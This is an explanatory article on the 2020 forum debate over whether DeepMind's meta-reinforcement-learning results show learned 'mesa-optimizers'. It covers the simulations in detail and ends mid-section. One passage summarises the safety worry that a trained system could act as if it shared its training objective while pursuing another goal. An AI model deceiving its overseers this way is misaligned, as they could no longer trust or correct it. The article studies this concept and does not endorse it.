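# The 2020 debate over whether DeepMind's meta-reinforcement-learning results showed learned optimizers

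## What was the dispute about, and which ideas does it rest on?

In August 2020, contributors to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites whose users write about the risks of advanced AI, disagreed over how to interpret a neuroscience paper. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) was by Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues at the London AI company DeepMind. Adam Scholl, who wrote about it on both sites, took it to show that training by reward can spontaneously produce a second learning algorithm inside a neural network. This seemed relevant to a worry among safety researchers about "mesa-optimizers", trained models that run an optimization process of their own. Rohin Shah, Evan Hubinger, Nevan Wichers and others replied that standard theory predicts the result, and that it is little or no evidence about mesa-optimization.

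### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. In deep RL the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights (written $\theta$ below) to increase the total reward.

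Wang and colleagues used a standard training method, Advantage Actor-Critic. Alongside its choice of action the network outputs an estimate $V$ of the reward still to come, and the training algorithm compares that estimate with $R$, the return that followed. The central part of the update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \delta_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta), \qquad \delta_t = R_t - V(s_t),$$

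where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. If things went better than estimated, $\delta$ is positive and the update makes the action more probable in similar situations. If they went worse, it makes the action less probable. (The full rule has two more terms, one that improves the estimate and one that discourages the policy from settling on a single action too early.) The steps are small, 0.0007 being the default learning rate in the paper, so training needs a great many of them.

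A network also has activations, the signals that pass through it while it computes. In a plain feedforward network they vanish once the output appears. A recurrent network feeds some of them back to itself at the next step, which gives it a memory:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, o_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1};\,\theta).$$

Here $h_t$ is the internal state, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are the previous action and its reward, which Wang and colleagues supplied as extra inputs. Because $h_t$ can store information about earlier steps, the network may respond differently to the same observation at step 50 than at step 1, even though its weights have not changed.

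The simplest task in the paper is a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses left or right, and each side pays out with an unknown probability, say 25% on the left and 75% on the right. Over 100 choices, a player who knew the odds would collect about 75 rewards, and a player choosing at random about 50. To get close to 75 without knowing the odds, a player has to try both sides for a while (exploration) and then stay with the better one (exploitation). The hard part is deciding when to stop exploring. Researchers have designed learning algorithms for this problem, including Thompson sampling, and Wang and colleagues compared their network with several of them.

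### A slow loop and a fast one

If the payout probabilities never change, the update rule above can solve the bandit without memory. Rewards on the right keep raising the probability of going right, and the answer ends up stored in the weights. If the experimenter instead draws new probabilities every 100 choices, neither side is better on average, so a fixed preference is useless. A good player has to find out after each draw which side pays more.

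Each of these runs on one task is an episode. The network's memory persists within an episode, but Wang and colleagues reset it to a standard starting state at the beginning of each one, so only the weights carry anything over from one bandit to the next.

Training a recurrent network like this, by RL on a long series of related tasks, is called meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL). It involves two learners that work at very different speeds. The outer learner is the algorithm that the programmers wrote. It changes the weights a little at a time, and in one of the DeepMind simulations it took about 15,000 episodes. The inner learner is the procedure that the trained network runs in its activations to adapt to the current task. It changes $h_t$ at each step, and what it has learned is lost when the episode ends. In the bandit case, the outer learner produces a network that can play this kind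 of bandit, and the inner learner works out that the right-hand side of the current bandit gives more reward.

The design predates 2018. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that one RL algorithm trains and whose recurrent dynamics implement "a second, quite separate RL procedure". Yan Duan and colleagues published a closely related design the same year under the name RL². Outside accounts make the same distinction. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) attributes the fast adaptation to the network's internal dynamics, while the training algorithm gradually accumulates knowledge about the structure that the tasks share. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives much the same account. Even Shah, the sharpest critic in 2020, thought it reasonable to describe the network as having its own learning algorithm,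 though he thought it equally reasonable to describe it as a policy that takes its past observations into account.

Freezing the weights tests whether the adaptation happens in the activations. After training, Wang and colleagues held every weight fixed and gave the network new bandits, and it still went from trying both sides to favouring the better one. The outer learner could no longer change the weights, so this shift could only come from the network's internal state. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) emphasised the test in a DeepMind post for general readers, and it later impressed some of Scholl's readers.

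In the test, a network with frozen weights improves only within an episode, making better choices at trial 80 than at trial 5. Its memory resets with each new task, so it does not keep getting better at bandits in general.

### Optimizers inside optimizers

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the safety literature. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Producing good results is not enough. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it. A planning program that generates possible plans and picks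 the one with the best score is an optimizer.

Ordinary training is also an optimization process, since gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights step by step) searches through possible weights for those that do well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in RL is generally the expected total reward. Sometimes the trained network might itself be an optimizer. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and its mesa-objective is the criterion by which it chooses among the candidates in its own search. The term refers to the network itself, considered as something that runs an optimization process, and they warn against picturing a small agent inside it.

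Programmers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Training favours a mesa-objective that gives good results on the training tasks, and more than one may do so. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent then meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors, or it may competently head for the red objects. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of getting the base objective to match what the programmers want.

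*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives two reasons to count mesa-optimizers as a safety problem. First, a system could end up running a powerful search that its programmers never meant it to run, and take extreme actions as a result. Second, even where the search is wanted, it could pursue the wrong goal in new situations without becoming any less capable. The paper's main concern is a system that understands the training objective well enough to behave as if it shared it, while pursuing something else. The paper also states that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

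An inner learner is not necessarily a mesa-optimizer. A network could adapt within an episode by following a fixed rule for updating its state, with no candidates to compare and no explicit objective for comparing them. A good part of the 2020 debate was about whether the DeepMind network does more than that, and whether the definition of a mesa-optimizer should require more.

Still, Scholl's readers had a reason to connect meta-RL with mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues expected several conditions to favour mesa-optimizers, including varied tasks and memory that lasts from step to step, as in recurrent networks, and meta-RL has both. In discussing related work, they singled out the 2016 meta-RL papers as the existing research that seemed closest to producing mesa-optimizers. They wrote that, according to DeepMind, the network "implements its own optimization procedure". The DeepMind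 paper's abstract refers to an RL procedure, which is not obviously the same thing under a definition of optimization that requires search.

### From the paper to the threads

Wang and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 6 April 2018, and DeepMind announced the *Nature Neuroscience* version on 14 May in its post for general readers. The paper reached the safety forums two years later through a podcast. Matthew Botvinick, its corresponding author, was DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. He had studied medicine before taking a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Matthew Botvinick*. His long interview with Lex Fridman was released on 3 July 2020 as episode *#106* of the Lex Fridman Podcast. About an hour in, they turned to meta-RL, and Botvinick described a second learning algorithm emerging from the first as if out of thin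 air.

On 12 August, Scholl posted notes on the interview and the paper. He later told Shah that he did not work in machine learning or safety research, and he presented the post as a summary of what the researchers believed they had found. Some early commenters took it as evidence that mesa-optimization would be common and hard to avoid. Wichers, a commenter on the thread, doubted this, arguing that a very simple rule could solve such tasks. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, answered with a reading list on what meta-RL networks appear to compute. On 16 August, LessWrong's moderators curated the post, selecting it for a wider readership.

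Two days later Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI alignment), published *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*. Demski started from Wichers's doubt and asked whether people should worry about a system that steers toward a goal without searching. He also took up Gwern's question of why people saw an inner optimizer in the RL agents but not in GPT-3. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier, also got better at a task after seeing a few examples, with its weights frozen.

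Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, objected first in comments on Demski's post and then, on 19 August, at greater length in comments on Scholl's. By his account, Scholl's post had by then received more votes from Alignment Forum members than any before it. It bothered him that a community concerned with AI safety had treated a consequence of basic theory as important news, though he told Scholl he saw nothing wrong with one person writing the post. Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, agreed that the result was not new and was not really evidence about mesa-optimization, but explained why he had voted for the post anyway.

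The exchange went on until 24 August, and a few late comments followed in November. Before answering the criticism, Scholl wrote out Shah's position as four claims and asked whether he had them right. Shah corrected parts of the summary. Scholl still could not reconcile Shah's position with the researchers' attitude. Nearly all of them had published on machine learning before, and he found it hard to believe that they had been surprised by something that anyone who knew the basics of RL should have expected.

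## What did the DeepMind experiments do and find?

Wang and colleagues presented their 2018 paper as a theory of the brain. They supported the theory with an introductory demonstration on bandits and six numbered simulations, each imitating experiments that other laboratories had run on monkeys, rats or people. They stated on the journal's reporting form that they "only report computer simulations".

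### One small network for nearly everything

The simulations share a design, with minor variations. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network that holds information well over many steps. It has 48 units in most of the simulations, and its inputs are the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward.

An ordinary recurrent network recomputes its whole state at every step, so it has to learn how to copy information forward without garbling it. An LSTM has a store, the cell state, that carries over by default:

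$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b), \qquad h_t = u_t \circ \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $x_t$ combines the three inputs, $c_t$ is the cell state, and $h_t$ is the signal used to choose the action and passed to the next step. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $u_t$ are sets of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old cell state to keep, how much new information to let in, and how much of the cell state to pass on. The sign $\circ$ means multiplication unit by unit. Each gate depends on $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ through its own weights. The outer learner sets all these weights, and anything the network learns about the current bandit must be stored in $c_t$ and $h_t$.

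Wang and colleagues trained the network with Advantage Actor-Critic and backpropagation through time. This second method traces an outcome back through the network's earlier states, here in windows of 100 to 300 steps, to find which weights contributed to it. Training can therefore shape what the network stores as well as how it reacts. By default, they discounted future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one.

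In the Harlow simulation, which used pictures, the network's memory was reset to all zeros at the start of each episode. In the other five simulations, training adjusted the starting state along with the weights, so the memory could already hold some information from training when an episode began.

The researchers chose settings that seemed sensible and adjusted them slightly so that the networks learned the tasks reliably, but they did not tune the networks to fit the animal data. They were looking for qualitative resemblance, so a match between network and monkey in what follows means only that the two showed a similar pattern.

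| Simulation | Living subjects in the original experiments | Training episodes | Test episodes with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory bandits | none | 20,000 | 300 |
| 1. Two targets with shifting odds | monkeys | about 15,000 | 500 |
| 2. Stable and volatile periods | people | 40,000 | 400 |
| 3. Reversals | monkeys | 100,000 | 1,200 |
| 4. Two-step task | people, rats | 10,000 | 300 |
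| 5. Harlow's task with pictures | monkeys | about 100,000 on each of 32 parallel copies | new episodes with unseen pictures |
| 6. Blocking and triggering dopamine | rats | about 66,700 | 1,333 |

### The bandits

The introductory demonstration came from earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2016). The program drew the two payout probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode. Training took 20,000 episodes, or two million choices.

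The researchers scored the network by cumulative regret, the expected reward that a player gives up by not always choosing the best arm:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the better arm's expected reward and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm chosen at trial $t$. On a 25/75 bandit every wrong choice adds 0.5, so a player who chooses at random has a regret of about 25 after 100 trials.

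The comparison algorithms were Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payout for each arm from its current beliefs and plays the highest; UCB, which gives extra credit to arms it has tried less often; and Gittins indices, which served as the optimal benchmark. The network's regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and UCB and higher than that of the Gittins method. These results flatter the network a little, since they average the best five of 100 randomly drawn training settings. (The researchers did at least pick the five on one half of the test episodes and score them on the other half.)

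They also removed the reward from the network's inputs, changing nothing else, and performance fell to chance on all the bandit tasks. In this design, then, the outer learner uses the reward to adjust weights, and the network also uses it, as an ordinary input, to work out which arm gives rewards.

In a variant of the task, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a losing streak on the left arm was also evidence for the right. A network trained on these linked bandits found the better arm faster than one trained on independent arms. Standard bandit algorithms like UCB do not exploit such a link unless somebody adapts them to it. The outer learner does not encode the link either, so the network must have learned it from the training tasks. Wang and colleagues rely a good deal on this result to support their claim that the inner learner is a different algorithm from the one that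 produced it, and one that suits its tasks.

The researchers also examined the network's activity on the linked bandits. As rewards came in, the pattern of activity moved in one of two directions, one for each arm. When the arms were close in value, it sometimes started in the wrong direction and turned back once later results contradicted the early ones. The network also took longer to settle on an arm when the odds were 60/40 than when they were 25/75. These findings are consistent with the network keeping a running tally of evidence in its activity.

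Wang and colleagues argued that the effect depends on recurrence rather than on the LSTM's particular gates, but they did not test this. *Learning to Learn in Two Armed Bandit Tasks with Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, gives the claim some support. In that work, simpler recurrent networks also learned to learn on two-armed bandits and exploited the relationship between the arms. How these networks do so internally is not yet known.

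### Dopamine as the outer learner

In neuroscientists' standard account of learning from reward, which was established well before this paper, a short burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals a reward prediction error, meaning that things went better than expected. This error corresponds to $\delta$ in the training rule. The signal changes the strength of connections in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and so makes actions that led to reward more likely.

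Two sets of findings were hard to reconcile with this account. First, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seemed to be doing reinforcement learning of its own. The ongoing activity of its neurons keeps track of recent actions and rewards and the current value of each option. Second, dopamine signals sometimes reflected knowledge of a task's structure, which simple associations between actions and rewards would not provide.

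Wang and colleagues proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to be a learning system in its own right. They assumed that the prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus that connect to it, works like a recurrent network whose inputs include information about recent actions and rewards; that dopamine adjusts the connections between neurons (synapses) in that network by reinforcement learning; and that the animal meets a long series of related tasks. Under these conditions, they argued, the slow adjustment of synapses shapes the network's activity until that activity carries out a second, faster kind of reinforcement learning. In their analogy, dopamine-driven changes to synapses are the outer learner and prefrontal activity is the inner learner.

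The theory therefore has dopamine change synapses over a longer timescale than the standard account does, in which these changes should be able to alter behaviour within seconds. Wang and colleagues knew of no experiment in which a burst of dopamine lasting less than a minute had changed synapses significantly, and many studies had found delays of minutes. They counted this in favour of their theory, because it attributes quick adjustments to neural activity and so allows synapses to change slowly.

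### Shifting odds

The first simulation follows two studies, by Lau and Glimcher (2005) and by Tsutsui and colleagues (2016), in which monkeys chose between two targets by moving their eyes and sometimes got juice. In the simulated version, the chance that option $a$ pays out depends on how long the agent has neglected it:

$$p(a) = 1 - \left[1 - p_0(a)\right]^{\,n(a)+1},$$

where $p_0(a)$ is a baseline probability, fixed for the episode, and $n(a)$ is the number of trials since the agent last chose $a$. The two baselines add up to 0.5. Suppose they are 0.1 and 0.4. The poorer option pays 10% of the time when the agent has just used it, but after five trials of neglect that has risen to 47%, better than another go at the richer one. So a good player mostly chooses the richer option and visits the poorer one now and then. The monkeys did something like this, dividing their choices roughly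 in proportion to what each target yielded, and the network with frozen weights did the same.

The researchers had left some baseline values (0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4) out of training, and the network's behaviour followed the same pattern on those, so it had not memorised a response for each set of odds. But the missing values lay between values it had seen, so the test shows that the network can interpolate within a familiar kind of problem and gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

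Tsutsui and colleagues had also recorded from neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and found activity that reflected the previous choice, the previous reward, the current value of the targets and the upcoming choice. Wang and colleagues found units in the network that correlated with each of these. The correlations with the previous choice and reward prove little, since the network receives both as inputs. The correlation with value is more interesting, because the network has to compute value from the episode's history.

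### Stable and volatile periods

The second simulation concerns how much weight to give a single surprising result. If the odds rarely change, a loss on the good side is probably bad luck and should not change one's mind much. If they change often, the same loss may mean that the sides have switched. One can describe this with a simple learning rule in which the estimated value $V$ of an option moves toward each new result $r$:

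$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new outcome shifts an estimate. Behrens and colleagues (2007) had found that people use a higher rate when the odds are volatile, as an ideal statistical reasoner would, and brain scans had shown that activity in a prefrontal region followed the estimated volatility.

Wang and colleagues gave their network test episodes of 200 trials. In 100 stable trials, one option was rewarded 75% of the time throughout. In 100 volatile trials, the reward probabilities flipped between 20% and 80% every 25 trials. The researchers fitted the rule above to the network's choices, ten trials at a time. The fitted learning rate rose in volatile periods and fell in stable ones, as it had in people. About 37% of the network's units tracked the volatility. In a supplementary test, the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked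 it most strongly, and the learning rate dropped. Because this test intervened on the units, it is better evidence than a correlation that they help set how fast the network adapts.

Wang and colleagues stressed that the network's learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer learner's, which was 0.00005. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the outer rate scales changes to weights, while the inner rate is a number that the researchers fitted to behaviour and may not exist in the network as such. A more convincing difference is that the inner rate varied with the circumstances, whereas the outer learner had a fixed rate during training and was switched off during the test.

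The network was trained on 40,000 episodes in which the volatility itself kept changing, as a substitute for the lifetime's experience of stable and unstable situations that people brought to the laboratory. Wang and colleagues also changed the statistical model that Behrens and colleagues had used, which increased the benefit of adjusting the learning rate. They reported similar results with the original model but did not show them.

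### Reversals

In an experiment by Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2010), monkeys looked at a target on the left or the right. Only one side gave juice at a time, and the sides swapped occasionally. After a monkey discovered that one side had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other side, before it had tried that side again. The neurons behaved as if the monkey had worked out that if the left no longer gave juice, the right must.

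The simulated agent's prediction errors followed the same pattern. The reason is simple enough. In the one-step form of the error that the researchers used here,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

the expectation $V$ comes from the recurrent network (with $\gamma$ the discount factor). Training had given the network activity patterns that stood for "left is paying" and "right is paying", and a single disappointment was enough to flip it from one to the other. Its expectations for both sides changed at once, and so did the errors. On this theory, dopamine signals look clever because the prefrontal cortex supplies the predictions.

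The monkeys' dopamine response was smaller for the inferred change than for the one they had experienced. The model did not reproduce this difference, though recordings from another brain area, the lateral habenula, matched the model more closely. The design is also puzzling, because the rewarded side could switch only at the start of a five-trial episode, which is when the network's memory is reset according to the general methods. A network with no memory of the previous episode could not notice a reversal, so the memory presumably carried over in this simulation.

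In the fourth simulation, the two-step task, a network trained by simple trial and error made the kind of choices that researchers usually attribute to planning.

### Pictures the network had never seen

The fifth simulation is the furthest from a plain bandit. It is based on an experiment from the 1940s in which the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered some food. The monkey chose one, the objects changed places at random, and after six rounds Harlow brought out two new objects. At first the monkeys were slow to find the right object in each pair. After much practice they needed only one try, and then stuck with their first choice if it was right or switched if it was wrong.

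Wang and colleagues turned this into a task on a simulated computer screen. The agent saw an 84-by-84-pixel image and had to look at a cross in the centre, then turn its view to one of two photographs. It received a reward of 1 for the right photograph and −1 for the wrong one. The network was larger than the others, with 256 LSTM units fed by an image-processing network. The researchers trained it on 1,000 photographs and tested it on another 1,000 it had never seen. With its weights frozen, it chose at chance on the first trial of each new pair and almost perfectly from the second trial on.

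They also trained networks on a version of the task that replaced the unrewarded photograph with a new one on every trial, so that an agent could not succeed by learning which picture to avoid. These networks did just as well.

This result shows more than the bandit results do, because the pictures were new and no fixed preference for particular pictures could solve the task. The network had to link reward to an arbitrary image after a single piece of feedback and remember that link while the images swapped sides. However, the network acquired the general procedure during training, and every test episode had the same structure as the training episodes.

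The fast inner learner was also hard to get. The researchers trained 50 networks, and only 14 reached top performance after about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies. The published learning curves average those 14. Much of the early training went into learning to look at the screen, and the successful networks took between 1,810 and 29,080 episodes to get past that stage. They then needed another 1,500 to 82,760 episodes to go from above chance to top performance. So a fast inner learner doesn't always appear within a given amount of training, even when the ingredients are present.

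Michaël Trazzi had a similar experience when he re-implemented two of the simulations, as he described in FloydHub's *Meta-RL*. He reproduced the two-step result. For Harlow's task, he simplified the input to a number identifying each picture and used 48 units and a single copy of the agent. Of five networks, the best levelled off at about 10 points out of a possible 25 per episode, and one stayed at zero. Each of his runs lasted about 10,000 episodes, compared with about three million in total for each DeepMind network, and he suspected that his network was too small. His failure on Harlow's task is weak evidence against DeepMind's result, but it suggests that the result is sensitive to scale and settings.

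### Blocking and triggering dopamine

The last simulation models an experiment by Stopper and colleagues (2014), in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large one. When the experimenters blocked dopamine just as a lever delivered food, the rats came to like that lever less. When they triggered dopamine just as the risky lever gave no food, the rats came to like it more. These results look like direct support for the standard account, in which dopamine immediately strengthens or weakens synapses.

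Wang and colleagues offered another explanation. If dopamine also carries information about recent rewards into the prefrontal network, then manipulating it gives the network false information, which will change the network's choices without changing its synapses. To test whether this could work, they split the model into two LSTMs of 48 units each. One estimated value, and the other chose actions and received the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. The safe option always gave a reward of 1, and the risky one gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 12.5% or 50%, so the risky option was worth 0.5 on average in some episodes and 2 in others. The agent had to try each option five times and then had 20 free choices.

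After normal training, the researchers froze the weights and altered the prediction error before it reached the network. They subtracted 4 when the risky option paid out (to imitate blocking dopamine), subtracted 1 when the agent took the safe option, or added 1 when the risky option paid nothing (to imitate triggering dopamine). The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' had.

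The shift therefore came from the network's activity. This shows only that the rats' behaviour has a second possible explanation, because the experiment did not separate fast synaptic change from false information. The simulation also depends on the researchers' choice to feed the prediction error into the network as an input, though they found that this version behaved much like the original on the tasks from the first five simulations.

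The DeepMind researchers suggested experiments that could distinguish their account of dopamine and the prefrontal cortex from others. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system, interfering with dopamine bursts during initial training should hinder the development of planning-like behaviour. If the planning-like part of dopamine signals comes from the prefrontal cortex, damaging or silencing that region should remove it. They also listed simplifications in their model, such as treating the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network although its regions do different things.

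### Checking the forum's version

Scholl's post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020), gets the outline of the theory right but makes a few mistakes, the most important of which is about where the prefrontal network keeps what it learns. Scholl correctly wrote that the network mostly uses activity-based memory, but wrongly explained this as "directly in the dopamine distributions". In the theory, the prefrontal cortex holds what it has learned about the current task in the activity of its own recurrent circuits, the counterpart of $c_t$ and $h_t$. Dopamine trains those circuits and may carry information to them about recent rewards, but they do not store what they learn in it. The mistake may come from the DeepMind post for general readers, in which Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick wrote of "abstract model-based information directly encoded in dopamine".

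Scholl also presented dopamine's main purpose as creating the second algorithm, in contrast to the older idea that it updates synaptic weights. In the paper, dopamine creates the second algorithm by changing the weights, which makes the network's activity behave as a learning algorithm. As the paper describes it, the older idea is more about synapses in the striatum than in the prefrontal cortex. Scholl made a smaller mistake about the monkeys, describing implanted "neuroimaging devices" when the experimenters recorded from individual neurons. The brain scans were from the human study of stable and volatile periods.

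He lists three requirements for the effect: a memory, weights that change by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar input data. Wang and colleagues also required the network's inputs to include information about recent actions and rewards. Without the reward input, the bandit network could not learn at all. This condition is easy to meet, since they expected any signal that reliably accompanies reward, such as the taste of juice, to be enough. Still, the researchers built it into the set-up, and his list omits it. "Similar input data" is also looser than the paper's condition, which is a series of related tasks whose details change, so that the agent has something to find out each time.

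Shah described the paper as a study of bandit problems. That description fits the introductory demonstration and the simulations with shifting odds, volatile periods and dopamine, which all involve choosing between two options with uncertain rewards. It leaves out the two-step task, in which a choice leads by chance to one of two further situations, and it understates the complexity of the Harlow simulation, in which the agent works from pixels and has to deal with pictures it has never seen. But his objection does not depend on this description, because in every one of these tasks something important is hidden from the agent at the start, and the agent can do well only by using what it has observed so far.

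## Did the learning algorithm appear on its own, or was it trained for?

In his interview with Lex Fridman, Botvinick said that the second learning algorithm emerged "out of thin air". He thought three conditions were enough to produce it: a system with memory, reinforcement learning that shapes how the system uses that memory, and training on a series of related tasks. When these hold, he said, "You can't stop it". Scholl repeated the claim in his post.

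Botvinick was right that nobody wrote the inner algorithm. DeepMind's programmers wrote the training algorithm, the network's equations and the tasks, and none of that code specifies how the network should change its choices after a win or a loss. But researchers can train for a procedure without writing it, and a procedure can appear often without appearing every time. The two 2016 papers that introduced the method are relevant to both points.

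### What the designers were aiming at

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang and colleagues presented their method as an extension of older work on supervised learning, in which the training signal is the correct answer rather than a reward. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues had trained a recurrent network on a series of related prediction problems, giving it the correct answer to the previous step as an extra input at each step. After enough training, the network got better at a new problem while its weights stayed constant. Cotter and Conwell had published a paper on this idea, *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, in 1990.

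Wang and colleagues gave the network its previous action and the reward it had earned as input, instead of the previous answer, and trained it by reinforcement learning. They said they wanted to show that this setup could learn an RL algorithm suited to a given family of tasks. Before simulating Harlow's experiment, they expected the network to show the same one-try learning as the monkeys. So they were looking for an inner learner, and a precedent gave them reason to expect one.

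The other paper, *RL$^2$* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), from a group at UC Berkeley and OpenAI, is even more explicit about this aim. It proposed treating the agent's own learning process as the objective and optimizing it with a standard RL algorithm. The name refers to this use of reinforcement learning to learn a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Their agent gets several attempts at each task, and its memory persists from one attempt to the next. When the task changes, the memory resets. For a task $M$ drawn from a family $\rho$, with $n$ attempts of $T$ steps each, training maximizes

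$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim \rho}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{nT} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sum runs over all the attempts at one task. In their maze experiment, for example, the agent had two attempts at the same maze. It earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step on the way. A network that remembers where the target was, and goes straight there on the second attempt, loses less. Training on the combined total therefore strengthens whatever in the weights helps the network to remember and use the location. In principle it also favours a thorough look around on the first attempt, if that saves enough steps on the second.

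The two groups made similar choices:

| Choice | Wang and colleagues, 2016 | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | LSTM, with 48 units in most experiments | GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) with 256 units |
| Extra inputs | Previous action and reward, plus the trial number in bandits | Previous action and reward, plus a signal that an attempt has ended |
| When memory resets | At each new task | At each new task, but not between attempts at the same task |
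| Family of tasks | Bandits with independent, linked or changing arms, the two-step task, Harlow's task | Bandits with 5 to 50 arms, small random decision problems, mazes |
| Outer learner | Advantage Actor-Critic | Trust Region Policy Optimization, another standard RL algorithm |
| Training objective | Total reward over the task | Total discounted reward over all attempts at the task |

Each of these choices makes it easier or more profitable for the network to adapt. The extra inputs supply the evidence that it needs, the persistent memory lets it keep the evidence, and the changing tasks mean that no single response will do for all of them. Because the objective covers the whole run, the network can gain by giving up some reward early on to find out more. (Why the best policy in such a setting has to adapt is a question for reinforcement learning theory.)

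### What they left to training

The designers did not specify how to keep track of the arms, how quickly to change course, or when to stop exploring. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both the fast adaptation and the balance between exploring and exploiting as implicit in the RL² design. The objective creates the need to explore without a separate instruction to do so.

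One example is a bandit with eleven arms in the 2016 DeepMind paper. Of the ten ordinary arms, nine paid 1 and one paid 5, and the program moved the good arm at random for each episode. The eleventh arm paid only 0.1 to 1, but its payout revealed the position of the good arm: 0.2 meant the second arm, 0.3 the third, and so on. The agent had only five pulls per episode. On the first pull, an ordinary arm paid 1.4 on average and the eleventh paid 0.55, so a player who cared only about the next reward would never choose the eleventh.

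The trained network chose the informative eleventh arm once and then took the good arm four times, which yields 20.55 on average. Trying the ordinary arms one by one and staying with the good arm once found would average 11. Thompson sampling searched this way even when the researchers gave it the true odds. UCB did worse because it tried every arm once, even after finding the good one. The researchers didn't tell the network to give up immediate reward for information, but they built a task in which doing so was the best strategy. They also always put the informative arm in the same place, so the weights could store its position.

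The researchers' choice of tasks also determined much of how the inner learner behaved, even if that learner appeared on its own. Wang and colleagues trained networks on five kinds of two-armed bandit and tested each network on all five. On independent arms, networks trained on linked arms did worse than networks trained on independent ones. Networks trained on easy odds (10/90) or medium odds (25/75) did about as well on hard odds (40/60) as networks trained on hard odds, and sometimes marginally better. Networks trained only on hard odds adapted poorly to the others.

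The best evidence for Botvinick's side comes from an experiment that its authors had not interpreted as meta-learning. Mirowski and colleagues (2016) trained agents to find a goal in a simulated maze, with the layout fixed and the goal in a new place each episode. The agents took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time in an episode and about 30 on later visits. A feedforward network showed no such improvement. Wang and colleagues pointed out that this is meta-RL, and argued that using RL to train any network with memory on a series of related tasks is "almost certain" to involve the same kind of meta-learning. Four years later, Botvinick, a co-author of Wang's paper, made much the same claim without the "almost".

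An inner learner can form even when the experimenters aren't trying to produce one. But whatever Mirowski and colleagues called their result, their setup had the ingredients for an inner learner, because they gave their successful agent its previous action and reward as inputs and moved the goal each episode.

"Spontaneous" is a reasonable word for how the network acquired its particular procedure, which nobody designed and which differed from the training algorithm. The word is misleading for the ability to adapt, because the outer learner optimized a score that a network could raise a great deal only by adapting. In the two 2016 papers, the researchers had chosen the score and the tasks for that reason. Wang and colleagues wrote that the result "emerges naturally from the setup rather than being specially engineered", which is true of the algorithm but understates how much engineering went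 into the setup.

### Which laboratory wrote what

Scholl cited the OpenAI paper in his reply to Shah. He wrote that its authors seemed to know machine learning well and described a similar result in similar terms. He quoted three passages as evidence and credited all of them to OpenAI.

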